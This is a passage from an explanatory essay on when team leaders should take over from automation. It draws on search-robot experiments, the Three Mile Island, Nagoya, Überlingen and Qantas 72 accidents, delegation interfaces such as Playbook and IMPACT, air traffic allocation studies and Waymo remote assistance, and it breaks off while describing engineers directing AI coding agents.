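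Operators in the search missions also took control of robots to gain speed. They explained that a robot needs time to plan its movements and slows down when it strays from its path, whereas a person with a good radio link can drive it at full speed. Late in a mission, manual driving could get a robot to an unexplored area before time ran out. But one operator set a waypoint, grew impatient with the robot's progress, took the controls and still failed to finish the section. He thought the two objects he had missed might have been there, and wished he had noticed that part of the course earlier. Looking more carefully at the map ten minutes earlier would probably have helped him more than driving fast at the end.

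Human intervention helped little when the machines were already doing well. In mission 12, robots exploring without human direction found all 16 objects, the last of them about four minutes sooner than the directed team had in mission 11. People also added little to tracking in the replanning experiment, where success depended on rapid calculation.

The operators' feelings were an unreliable guide to when they should intervene. One gave "panic" as a reason for switching to manual control. He also recalled a cave run outside the experiment in which operators who lacked confidence in the robots took over and rolled them, damaging the hardware. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they trusted them more and expected to intervene less, though they still could not always tell what a robot was trying to do. One suggested that every new operator begin by watching a mission without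 touching the controls. This would be easy to add to training, but new operators would also need to watch a mission like the sixth, in which the robots needed help and did not get it.

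## When has taking over caused an accident, and when has it prevented one?

Experimenters cannot put people in real danger, so most of the evidence that taking over can make a team less safe comes from accidents. Official investigators reconstruct what the automation was doing and what the people believed, and they sometimes judge what would have happened if the people had acted differently. Few of the well-known accidents involve one leader directing several machines, but all of them involve people deciding whether to let a machine continue.

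### Turning down a safety system that was working

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. The emergency cooling system started automatically and pumped in 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators cut this to less than 100.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) gave two reasons why the operators thought there was too much water in the reactor's cooling system when there was too little. A light in the control room showed only that a valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They were also used to keeping the water at a specified level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the system's pressure, and they feared that the whole system was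 filling up.

The commission was definite that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone. Instead, much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods.

This is the clearest case of people causing serious harm by overruling automation, but the operators also failed to intervene when they needed to. They could have stopped the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve, which the automation did not close. The leak went on for more than two hours.

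Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also interfered with the emergency cooling, but they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes and the reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, so there was no serious harm. One of the manufacturer's engineers warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do, so the operators at Three Mile Island lacked this knowledge of the system.

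More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. They had to choose which signals to believe, and they chose wrongly. Advice to trust the automation would not have helped them much, because the misleading light was part of the automation too.

### Taking over half of a task

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 was flying an Airbus A300 by hand towards Nagoya, Japan, when he accidentally triggered the lever for go-around mode, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The engines gained thrust and the aircraft rose above its proper path. The crew then switched on the autopilots with go-around mode still selected. The autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer, on the captain's instructions, kept pushing the control wheel forward to land.

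Two sets of tail surfaces raise and lower an A300's nose. The first officer was moving the elevators with the wheel, while the autopilots were moving the larger horizontal stabiliser. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Causes* (1996), from the official Japanese inquiry, the stabiliser went to its full nose-up position while he pushed the wheel forward to lower the nose, and no warning alerted the crew. The captain eventually took the controls, judged that landing would be difficult and decided to climb. By then, an automatic protection function had pushed the nose up further, and the aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed.

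The first officer had taken over only part of the job, so he and the autopilot were flying the aircraft towards different goals. The operations manual required him to disconnect the autopilot in this situation, but he did so only 40 seconds after the captain had noticed the wrong mode, according to *The A300 Crash in Nagoya*. If he had disconnected it at once, he could probably have landed by hand. If he had stopped pushing, the autopilot would probably have climbed away safely and the crew could have tried again.

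The investigators listed twelve factors, and several of them would have made almost any crew more likely to fail. Pilots could trigger the lever by accident during normal use of the thrust controls, and the manufacturer's manual did not explain the automatic system clearly. The crew did not sufficiently understand the change of mode or what happened when they overrode the autopilot. The manufacturer had recommended a modification that would have let pilots disconnect the autopilot in this mode by pushing firmly on the wheel. However, it had not classed the change as mandatory, and the airline had not yet made it.

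The Nagoya accident supports the third step of the five-step argument, in which a leader who does not understand a machine takes over its task. But the investigators also blamed the captain for taking the controls too late. A rule requiring people to wait longer before taking over would have made this delay worse.

### One crew follows the machine and the other follows the controller

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had a collision-avoidance system, which detects nearby aircraft and commands the pilots to climb or descend. Because the system does not fly the aircraft, pilots who disobey it are overriding it rather than taking over.

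The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend just before their onboard system issued an instruction to climb. The following timeline takes the intervals between these instructions from Learmount's article for FlightGlobal and the final seconds from an appendix by the German accident investigators, the BFU (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|
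| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The crew is already descending when the system commands a climb | At about this time, the system commands a descent and the crew obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | The controller has told the crew about other traffic | The system commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports the descent to the controller |
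| 8 | The system commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. They would probably have survived if both crews had followed the same rule. If both had obeyed their collision-avoidance systems, the Tupolev would have climbed while the 757 descended. If both had followed only the controller, the 757 would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. The 757's crew were right to descend, but this was safe only if the other crew climbed.

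The Tupolev's crew had a sensible reason to listen to the controller, who normally sees more of the traffic than any pilot. But his instruction did not take the systems' commands into account, and the 757's crew reported their descent to him only 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU, as quoted by FlightGlobal, concluded that the system's design allows only one procedure after a command, "and that is to follow" it. The international rules were less clear at the time, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* describes the investigators' concern that regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The investigation also criticised the air traffic control organisation, which accepted that it had not run its controller training and safety management properly.

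Überlingen is the best argument for forbidding people to override a machine in some situations. The people involved had seconds to act, and each crew's safety depended on what the other did. A drone coordinator who dismisses a flagged photograph is in a different position, because nobody else is about to act on the assumption that she will accept it.

### Correcting a machine that was wrong

Qantas Flight 72 is often told as a story of pilots saving an aircraft from its computers. The Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia on 7 October 2008 when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his control stick at once, and the crew landed the aircraft about 50 minutes later.

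The fault began in one of three units that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the flight control computers can lower the nose automatically. They normally used the average reading from two of the units and compared it with the third. When one reading clearly differed from the others, they replaced it with a remembered value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next reading as valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) explains that the faulty unit sent two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers accepted the second one and pushed the nose down.

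For about two seconds, the aircraft did not respond to the captain. It dropped 150 feet in that time, and had dropped 690 feet by the time he began to bring it back up. The false command lasted about as long as the delay, so it was ending when his action took effect. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously, mostly because the drop threw people without seat belts against the ceiling before any pilot could have reacted to prevent it.

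The aircraft would have lost more height without the captain's response, but the Bureau thought it very unlikely that the fault could have destroyed it. The computers were designed to turn off some of their automatic protections after repeated faults of this kind, and the sudden dive would have been milder near the ground. The flight is therefore weak evidence that taking over prevented a disaster, but better evidence that a person can take over well. The captain reacted promptly and did not pull back too hard; doing so could have injured more people.

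He flew by hand for the rest of the flight. The investigators concluded that this added to his workload, because the fault had not affected the second autopilot, though they found his distrust understandable. He could manage the extra work because the first officer spoke to air traffic control and the airline's engineers, while the second officer dealt with the cabin and adjusted the air pressure by hand. In terms of the five-step argument, the leader took over one task while other people attended to the rest of the team.

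A smaller intervention, switching off the part of the faulty unit that supplied air data, would have prevented the dive. But the crew received no message to do this, and the Bureau did not think it reasonable to expect them to work it out in two minutes. The manufacturer then issued a new procedure. When a similar fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the faulty part after 28 seconds and the aircraft did not dive.

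### Accepting a machine's mistake

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, killing three people. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriots also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 percent of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets.

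The British aircraft was a Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for identification, got no reply, and fired. The Ministry of Defence (2004) found that they acted in self-defence and complied with the rules of engagement. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it appeared to the aircrew to be working normally.

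The system mislabelled the Tornado, and the crew accepted the label when they needed to override it. The British board of inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. But waiting would have seemed reckless to people who believed a missile was about to hit them, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Caplin (2004), the defence minister who reported the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

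A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, judged that the Patriot systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from different sensors. A more active crew might still have fired if it had seen the same false symbol and received no reply from the Tornado.

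If operators had needed to approve every shot, they might have saved the two aircraft but missed some of the nine missiles. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) note in *The Human Side of Automation* that the system defeated ballistic missiles while running fully automatically with operators monitoring it, and that threats now approach too fast for people to manage without automation. Whether requiring approval would have saved lives overall depends on how many people each missile would have killed, which nobody can know.

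### Why people who rarely do a task take it over badly

The Patriot operators were partly out of the loop, meaning they had lost awareness or skill because automation had been doing the work. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) found that these officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley and colleagues treat loss of situation awareness and decay of skill as the two main problems of supervisory control.

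*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why taking over can go wrong. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people to do whatever they cannot automate, including stepping in when the machine fails. The person then has to take over in the hardest conditions with little practice.

An experienced operator changes a process smoothly with few actions, while a beginner overshoots the target and has to keep correcting. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched a machine for years may perform like a beginner. When he takes over, he may not be able to tell whether a fault or his own clumsy correction is making the process behave strangely. Making up for his mistakes also gives him more work when he needs to be less busy than usual.

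Knowledge fades too, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use, and because they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first generation of automated plants depended on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later supervisors would lack that experience.

A person who takes over also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge mentions manual operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening. The Qantas captain had returned from a rest break only seven minutes before his aircraft's fault began. He coped well, perhaps because the aircraft had been flying level in clear weather and he had little to catch up on. A drone coordinator who takes over halfway through a complicated search has more to catch up on.

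The person also cannot just watch closely and be ready to take over. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person can, the person cannot check each one in time and can judge only whether the overall result seems acceptable.

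Bainbridge based this argument on general research on skill and attention, and did not measure how quickly pilots lose the ability to fly by hand. The accidents offer little direct support for the claim about lost manual skill, because poor diagnosis contributed more to them than poor manual control. At Nagoya, the investigators stressed the crew's misunderstanding of the automation, and at Three Mile Island, the operators misread the state of the plant. The Qantas captain handled his aircraft well, although he had spent almost 2,500 hours in command of highly automated A330s.

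### How much practice does a leader need?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. A team leader could use quiet periods for this, as Rieth proposed for air traffic controllers.

Manual practice on real equipment has its own risks. The Nagoya accident began when the first officer made a slip while flying by hand. A simulator avoids this danger, but Bainbridge pointed out that it cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of. The Qantas fault was of this kind, since neither manufacturer had identified it. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general ways of solving problems as well as fixed responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a problem. At Three Mile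 Island, the procedure for a stuck valve did not state that the reactor would keep losing coolant unless someone closed the block valve.

How much practice helps also depends on how fast a failure develops. If a process can safely be left alone for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is wrong. With somewhat less time, a well-rehearsed first response may give her a few minutes to think. Bainbridge argued that if the failure takes only seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. The two seconds in which Qantas Flight 72 did not respond to its captain are an example of a failure this fast.

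Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might require the greatest investment in training the people who may have to take over. This training is hard to justify to whoever pays for it, because it will seem useless for years at a time.

### What accidents cannot show about frequency

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often taking over does harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots take over from automation on 10,000 flights, preventing an accident on 20 of them and causing one on 2. Investigators will write reports on the 2 accidents and blame a takeover for both. Most of the 20 successes will leave no more than a line in a technical log. Someone who read only the accident reports would conclude that pilots should stop taking over, but if they did, there would be 18 more accidents.

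The same problem affects failures to intervene. The two aircraft that Patriot crews shot down are famous, but nobody investigates the occasions when a crew correctly accepted the machine's output. To compare the risks of intervening and not intervening, a researcher needs to know how often people had the chance to step in, how often they did, and what happened each time.

Investigators can sometimes calculate how often a fault occurs. The Qantas dive was the only known case of its kind in over 28 million flight hours on the aircraft types concerned, or fewer than 4 per 100 million hours. That is the rate of one computer fault, not the rate at which pilots rescue aircraft from faults. Operators at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island wrongly reduced emergency cooling within 18 months of each other, so the error was probably not a one-off, but two cases are too few to calculate a rate.

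These accidents also provide little evidence about the fourth step of the argument, in which other team members suffer from neglect. In the harmful cases, people caused the task they were working on to go wrong. A leader who takes over can therefore endanger a team even when she has only one machine. The waiting-time calculations don't include this danger.

A whole transport system can provide better evidence than a handful of accidents, because its records include the uneventful days. The Washington Metro changed to manual driving after a crash in 2009 and began returning to automatic operation in December 2024. A researcher could compare journey times and the number of red signals overrun per million miles under manual and automatic operation. Comparing the months just before and after the change would be fairer than comparing 2009 with 2025, since trains, track and training can all change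 in fifteen years. If some lines switched before others, those still under manual control would show what would have happened without the switch.

Even a clear fall in signal overruns would not show which way of driving is safer. Overruns are common enough to count, but collisions are so rare that a decade of records may contain none, and the two can have different causes. If Bainbridge is right, the first results after a return to automatic operation may also be too favourable, because the drivers supervising the trains in those years will have driven by hand every working day until then. Later, many of the people in the cab will have hardly ever driven a train, and they may be less able to take over.

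## How can a leader delegate and correct without doing the task?

Suppose one of the coordinator's drones has a poor plan and three others will soon need her attention. If her only controls are a start button and a joystick, she has to let the drone follow that plan or fly it herself. Better designs give her several options between these two, and most of them take seconds.

### Who decides which tasks the machine does?

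Function allocation can be fixed, adaptive or adaptable. In a fixed allocation, designers or managers divide the tasks before work starts, and the division stays the same. For example, the drones always fly and the coordinator always checks the flagged photographs. Everyone knows who does what without spending time deciding. But if the flags start arriving faster than she can check them, she cannot pass any to the software.

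In an adaptive allocation, the machine changes the division of tasks. For example, the image software might begin sorting the flagged photographs when it detects that the coordinator has fallen behind. This helps her without demanding her attention when she is already overloaded, but she loses some control. If the threshold that triggers the change is wrong, the software may dismiss photographs she meant to examine, and she then has to work out which ones.

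In an adaptable allocation, the person changes the division of work. The coordinator keeps control, and she knows the current arrangement because she made it. But every change takes time, and she first has to notice that she needs one. Like the students in Patton's warehouse experiment, she may not ask for more help when the work gets harder.

Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, favour adaptable automation. They argue that it can improve situation awareness, balance mental workload and raise overall performance, and that delegation between people shows how to achieve this. A manager usually gives instructions as detailed as the occasion requires and leaves the rest to her subordinate, rather than doing the job herself or ignoring it.

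Leaders can also make some of these decisions before they get busy. The coordinator might tell the software to start sorting photographs whenever more than 20 are waiting, and to show her the ten most promising. The software then starts sorting at a threshold she chose, without needing her attention. This works well for problems she can foresee, such as a rush of flags at dusk.

### Calling a play

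In team sports, a captain can direct several players by calling out the name of a play, because they have all learned it beforehand. Miller and Parasuraman based a design called Playbook on this idea and built a prototype for planning uncrewed aircraft missions.

Playbook depends on a hierarchical task model, shared by the person and the machine, that divides each task into smaller ones. "Search the ravine" might consist of flying there, photographing both sides, flagging possible people and returning. Photographing a side might consist of choosing a height, a direction and a camera. The coordinator can give the whole task in one command or specify only the camera. Miller and Parasuraman therefore treat a level of automation as a pattern of roles and permissions for particular tasks, so a single drone can be free to choose its route but not its camera.

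The US Air Force Research Laboratory led development of a much larger system of this kind, IMPACT, in which one person directs simulated air, ground and sea vehicles defending a military base. The operator works through four steps.

1. Call a play. The operator names a type of task and a place, such as air surveillance at Point Alpha, using a mouse, a touchscreen or speech. The software recommends a vehicle after comparing travel time, fuel use and conditions, and finds the quickest route that avoids no-fly zones.
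2. Set constraints. The operator can add information that the software may lack, such as poor visibility, which affects the choice of vehicle and camera. She can also specify a sensor or tell the software what to optimise. It fills in whatever she leaves out.
3. Review the plan. The map shows the proposed route as a dashed line, and the operator confirms the play to start it.
4. Adjust it while it runs. A list shows the progress of every active play. The operator can change one detail, for example by making a circling aircraft fly a figure of eight, without planning the rest again.

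A system like this would reduce the coordinator's interaction time. If she needs only 30 seconds per drone instead of 2 minutes, and each drone still works alone for 8 minutes, her fan-out rises from 5 to 17 by the basic formula (8 ÷ 0.5 + 1). She could not lead 17 drones in practice, because their photographs alone would overwhelm her. With her four drones, though, she would be busy only about a quarter of the time, which leaves her room to deal with surprises.

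Experiments with simulated robots support the basic idea. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) describes three experiments in which people directed up to eight robots in a game of capture the flag, using plays, manual control by waypoints, or both. As the title states, the flexible interface improved performance. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017), in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, report that IMPACT let operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles effectively. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers helped build the system and a simulated base is more orderly than a real one.

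In an earlier trial of IMPACT, people had trouble getting the machine to register their commands. Six people completed a 20-minute mission with six vehicles, and the speech software got about 22 percent of the words in valid commands wrong. Most people used the mouse. Only one person tried the touchscreen during the mission, and he could not complete a play with it. A play saves attention only if the machine registers it the first time, and a coordinator who has to repeat "search the ravine" three times may well steer the vehicle with the joystick instead.

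Plays also cover only the situations someone thought of in advance. For anything else, an IMPACT operator can build a play from its parts with little help from the software or, in the later version, take manual control.

### Planning for shared work on one task

Some tasks need a person and a machine at the same time. A drone over the forest may have the best view of a dark shape between the trees, but the coordinator is much better at judging whether it is a rucksack or a shadow.

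In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues argue that levels of autonomy are an inadequate basis for designing a human-machine team, largely because they don't account for how much its members depend on each other. They propose coactive design instead and develop it further in *Coactive Design* (2014). The aim is to build robots that work less like remote-controlled tools or independent automatons and more like interdependent teammates.

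A coactive designer would approach the shape in the trees by first identifying what the coordinator and the drone need from each other. She needs to see the picture and know how long the drone can stay. The drone needs to receive her request for a lower angle and a signal when she has finished looking. The designer would then build in those exchanges, so that the coordinator can point at the shape on her screen and let the drone work out how to get closer.

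Under coactive design, a highly autonomous drone that can search a whole forest alone but cannot take a hint from a person may be a worse team member than a simpler drone that can take one. Coactive design also treats some interventions as a normal part of the work, since the designer expected the person to contribute at that point.

But shared work takes up the leader's attention. If the coordinator spends a minute helping the drones with each doubtful shape, she may have no time left for the ground crew. Coactive design is most useful to a team leader when a few seconds of her judgement make a large difference, or when another team member can help instead.

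### Giving whole flights to the machine

de Rooij (2025), in *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, tries to keep the work of the person and the machine apart. Air traffic control usually automates one function for every flight, which gradually turns the controller into a supervisor. de Rooij studied a different division, in which automation handles some flights completely and the controller handles the others by hand. The controller then stays in practice, and each aircraft has only one source of instructions.

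Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany, is developing a system of this kind. Its controllers took part in the experiments. In the first, six of them each worked through the same 95-minute simulation, usually with 15 to 30 aircraft in their airspace. They could give any flight to the automation and take it back whenever they liked.

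Coloured labels suggested whether the controller or the automation should handle each flight. For two controllers, the suggestions depended on how far the aircraft had to climb or descend, and for two others, on where it entered the airspace. The labels suggested that the fifth controller handle every flight, and that the automation handle every flight for the sixth.

Most of the controllers ignored the suggestions. The suggestions took no account of which aircraft would come close to each other. The automation could change an aircraft's height but could not send it on a shorter route, so controllers often took a flight, gave one instruction and handed it back. They had manual control for only 23 percent of the total flight time but issued 51 percent of the instructions. Of the flights that changed hands, 43 percent spent less than a minute with the controller.

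These short takeovers may explain why delegating more flights did not reduce controllers' reported workload. They had delegated most of the flying time but kept about half of the decisions. The automation also did not show them when it would start a climb or descent, and some took flights back to avoid being surprised.

The experiment also produced a mixed conflict, in which an aircraft directed by the controller and one directed by the automation are on course to come too close. The automation left all such conflicts to the controller. He noticed this one only when an alarm went off, because the automated aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft". At Maastricht, blue already marks aircraft that a colleague is controlling, so the colour may have encouraged him to ignore the blue aircraft.

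Two further studies looked for a better way to divide the flights. In one, ten controllers examined still pictures of traffic, and the time they took to detect conflicts depended mostly on how many aircraft they had not seen before. In the other, 15 controllers rated the complexity of 36 flights and largely agreed about which other aircraft made a flight more complicated. Close encounters mattered most. An allocation program might therefore not need to be tailored to each controller.

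### Dividing flights by flow or by interaction

In the final experiment, 14 controllers handled the same 25 minutes of traffic twice, once under each of two allocation schemes. Half started with each scheme. The traffic came from a real Saturday over Belgium, and each scheme gave the automation about half of the flights.

The flow scheme gave the automation the aircraft that needed to change height by less than 5,000 feet, along with all arrivals at and departures from Amsterdam. The interaction scheme used a simulation to predict which pairs of aircraft would come near each other, generally within 10 nautical miles, and gave each pair to either the controller or the automation. This time, controllers could not take flights back from the automation.

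de Rooij recorded the controllers' instructions, eye movements, workload ratings and use of a tool that predicts how close two aircraft will get, as well as the distance each aircraft flew. Except for the preferences, the figures below cover the first 20 minutes, because the controllers had many more flights under the flow scheme in the last five.

| Measure | Flow scheme | Interaction scheme |
|---|---|---|
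| Height instructions per controller | 33 | 41 |
| Alarms for aircraft about to come too close | 8 | 0 |
| Flights with a clearly shorter route, among those under manual control both times | 15 | 36 |
| Controllers who preferred the scheme (three had no preference) | 2 | 9 |

Controllers used the prediction tool equally often under both schemes, but under the interaction scheme they used it less on mixed pairs and more on pairs of their own aircraft, as intended. The eye-tracking results suggest that they also separated the two groups of aircraft more clearly, although overlapping labels made it hard to tell exactly which aircraft they were looking at.

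The evidence on workload is weaker. Workload ratings were significantly lower under the interaction scheme only in the last five minutes, when controllers handled 46 percent of the flights, compared with 63 percent under the flow scheme. Total distance flown hardly differed between the schemes. However, among flights that the automation handled under one scheme and a controller under the other, 109 flew clearly farther with the controller and only 18 with the automation. These figures count each flight once for every controller.

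The eight alarms involved eight different controllers and mostly had the same cause. Agreements between control centres require aircraft bound for Amsterdam to reach a certain height ten miles before a point near the Dutch border. The automation did not have this rule and brought them down later, into the path of an aircraft under manual control. The controllers could see that an earlier descent would solve the problem, but they had no way to request one and had to turn their own aircraft instead. Controllers told de Rooij they would have liked to "nudge" the automation.

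The flow scheme gave the Amsterdam arrivals to a program that lacked the rule, while the interaction scheme gave them to people who knew it, so a better-informed program might have reduced the difference between the schemes. Nobody worked the traffic without automation, so the experiment does not show that sharing flights with automation is better than manual control.

### Who should resolve a mixed conflict?

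de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describe three ways to resolve mixed conflicts. The controller can resolve them, either by moving the aircraft under manual control or by giving it to the automation, which then has both. The automation can propose a solution and wait for approval, or carry it out unless the controller objects in time. Or the automation can steer its own aircraft out of the way.

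The last option requires the least work from the controller, but moving the other aircraft might have been more efficient. If both sides try to resolve the conflict, they may also keep reacting to each other's changes. de Rooij recommends that the automation act by itself when the solution is straightforward, such as starting a descent the aircraft has to make anyway, and that controllers be able to ask it to resolve other conflicts. The automation also needs to follow the same rules as the controllers. Both sides must know in advance who will move, or they may act on incompatible instructions, as the crews did at Überlingen.

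### When the machine asks for help

In a later stage of Maastricht's plan, the automation would handle every flight and alert the controller when one fell outside the automation's "comfort zone". Driverless taxis already work roughly this way. When a car from the American robotaxi company Waymo encounters something its software cannot interpret confidently, such as cones across a lane, it can send a question to a person in a remote centre. That person looks through the car's cameras and might answer that the left lane is open, or suggest a path. The software keeps driving the car and can reject the suggestion.

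This arrangement, called remote assistance, keeps the interaction short. It also avoids remote steering, where a connection delay could cause a crash. One person can help many cars as long as they don't all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day, but so many requests arrived together that some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion.

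A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 people assist 600 cars and take 30 seconds to answer each request, so they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help about once every two hours, which keeps only two or three of the 20 people busy. In a power cut, each car needs an answer after every 10 minutes of driving. With 600 cars sharing 40 answers a minute, each car gets one every 15 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, half a minute getting its answer and the other four and a half waiting. At any moment, about 180 cars are stopped in the road, waiting for help.

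If the cars needed to send only half as many requests, the 20 people could keep up and the queue would almost disappear. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dead traffic lights more decisively. One person could also answer for a whole district by confirming that the lights are out and that every car there should follow the four-way-stop rule.

The same applies to a leader with only a few machines. If fog comes down and all four drones send requests about whether to continue, the coordinator should be able to answer them all at once. It also matters what a machine does while it waits. A drone can usually hover safely for a few minutes, but a taxi stopped in the middle of a junction is already obstructing traffic.

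### A ladder of interventions

These designs let a leader intervene in several ways, which can be ordered by how much of the work they leave to the machine, from most to least.

| Intervention | What the coordinator does | What the drone still does |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Reports that the ground crew has already searched the east bank | Decides whether and how to change its plan |
| Answer | Confirms that a shape is only a rock | Continues the search |
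| New goal or limit | Tells it to finish before dusk or stay north of the stream | Makes a new plan and carries it out |
| Change of plan | Chooses the next waypoint | Flies there and takes the photographs |
| Taking one stage | Sorts the photographs herself | Chooses the route and flies it |
| Taking over | Flies the drone by hand | Little or nothing |

A sensible rule is to use the mildest intervention that supplies what the machine lacks. If a drone lacks a fact, the leader should provide it. If it has the facts but a poor plan, a waypoint may be enough, as it probably would have been for the robots that stopped at a narrow gap in the Brisbane search missions. Taking over makes sense when the drone cannot carry out any plan safely, or when explaining the problem would take longer than the situation allows.

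The leader can use any of the options first, without starting with a hint and working through the rest. If a drone is heading for a cliff, she should immediately order it to stop or climb, then decide what to do next. A stop command gives her time to think, provided the machine can wait safely.

A leader can correct a machine in gradual steps only if the machine supports each step. De Rooij's controllers needed to give a hint or set a new limit, but the system allowed neither. A manager who wants leaders to take over less often should therefore first check whether the machine gives leaders a milder way to correct it.

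### Handing the task back

A leader who takes over a task can find it hard to hand back. Lee and Moray's operators rarely returned to automatic control, even when manual control was going badly, whereas de Rooij's controllers often gave a flight back within a minute. This is likely in part because the controllers had a definite job to do, such as sending an aircraft on a shorter route, and could tell when they had done it. A leader can likewise give herself a definite job when she takes over, so that she can tell when it is done.

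Before taking over, she should decide when she will hand control back. "Until the drone is clear of the trees" is a better condition than "until it is working properly", which may never seem true. A time limit also helps, because someone absorbed in flying can lose track of how long the others have been waiting. If she reaches the limit and still cannot hand the drone back, she can order it home or ask a deputy to look after the rest of the team.

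While the leader has control, the automation must not keep working toward its old goal, as the autopilots did at Nagoya. The display should show clearly who is flying, and one deliberate action should transfer the whole task or a defined part of it.

When the leader hands a task back, the machine also needs an update on the current situation. Air traffic controllers spend a minute or two briefing the colleague who relieves them on the weather, any closed areas and the flights that need extra attention. A drone needs similar information about the ground the coordinator covered while she had control, any new limits and how much battery remains for the search. Otherwise, it may return to the trees and repeat what made her take over.

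She should then check the drone's new plan before she returns control to it, and watch its first move if a mistake would be dangerous. After that, she needs to leave it alone and turn to whichever team member has waited longest or has the most urgent problem. If she keeps watching the drone just in case, she has less attention for the rest of the team.

A leader who repeatedly takes over for the same reason needs to make a lasting change. If the coordinator has to rescue a drone from the same stand of trees every afternoon, she can set a limit that keeps it out and send the ground crew there instead.

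## Does the argument hold for people who direct teams of AI agents?

An engineer who directs AI agents has much the same job as the coordinator on the mountain. She gives each agent a task, such as finding the cause of a crash. The agent then reads files, writes code and runs tests until it finishes, needs an answer or is interrupted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour, and that a growing number of them ran four or more agents at once. These are the company's own figures, and a day of agent time may achieve much less than a day of human labour.

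The engineer's attention is as limited as the coordinator's, so the first step of the argument applies to her too. Whether the later steps apply depends on what the agents do while she is busy and on whether she ever takes over their work.

### One engineer and 64 agents

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of leading agents. Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the Zig programming language. Jarred Sumner wanted to translate it into Rust, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. Agents did most of the translation in 11 days in May 2026, in about 50 workflows, each a loop of writing, reviewing and correcting. The success is self-reported, and Sumner has an interest in it because he works for Anthropic, the AI company that makes the agents and owns Bun, and used a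 model it had not yet released.

He first spent about three hours with an agent working out how each kind of Zig code should look in Rust. The agent wrote up the results as a guide for the other agents. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated each file, two more looked for mistakes without seeing the translator's working, and another corrected them.

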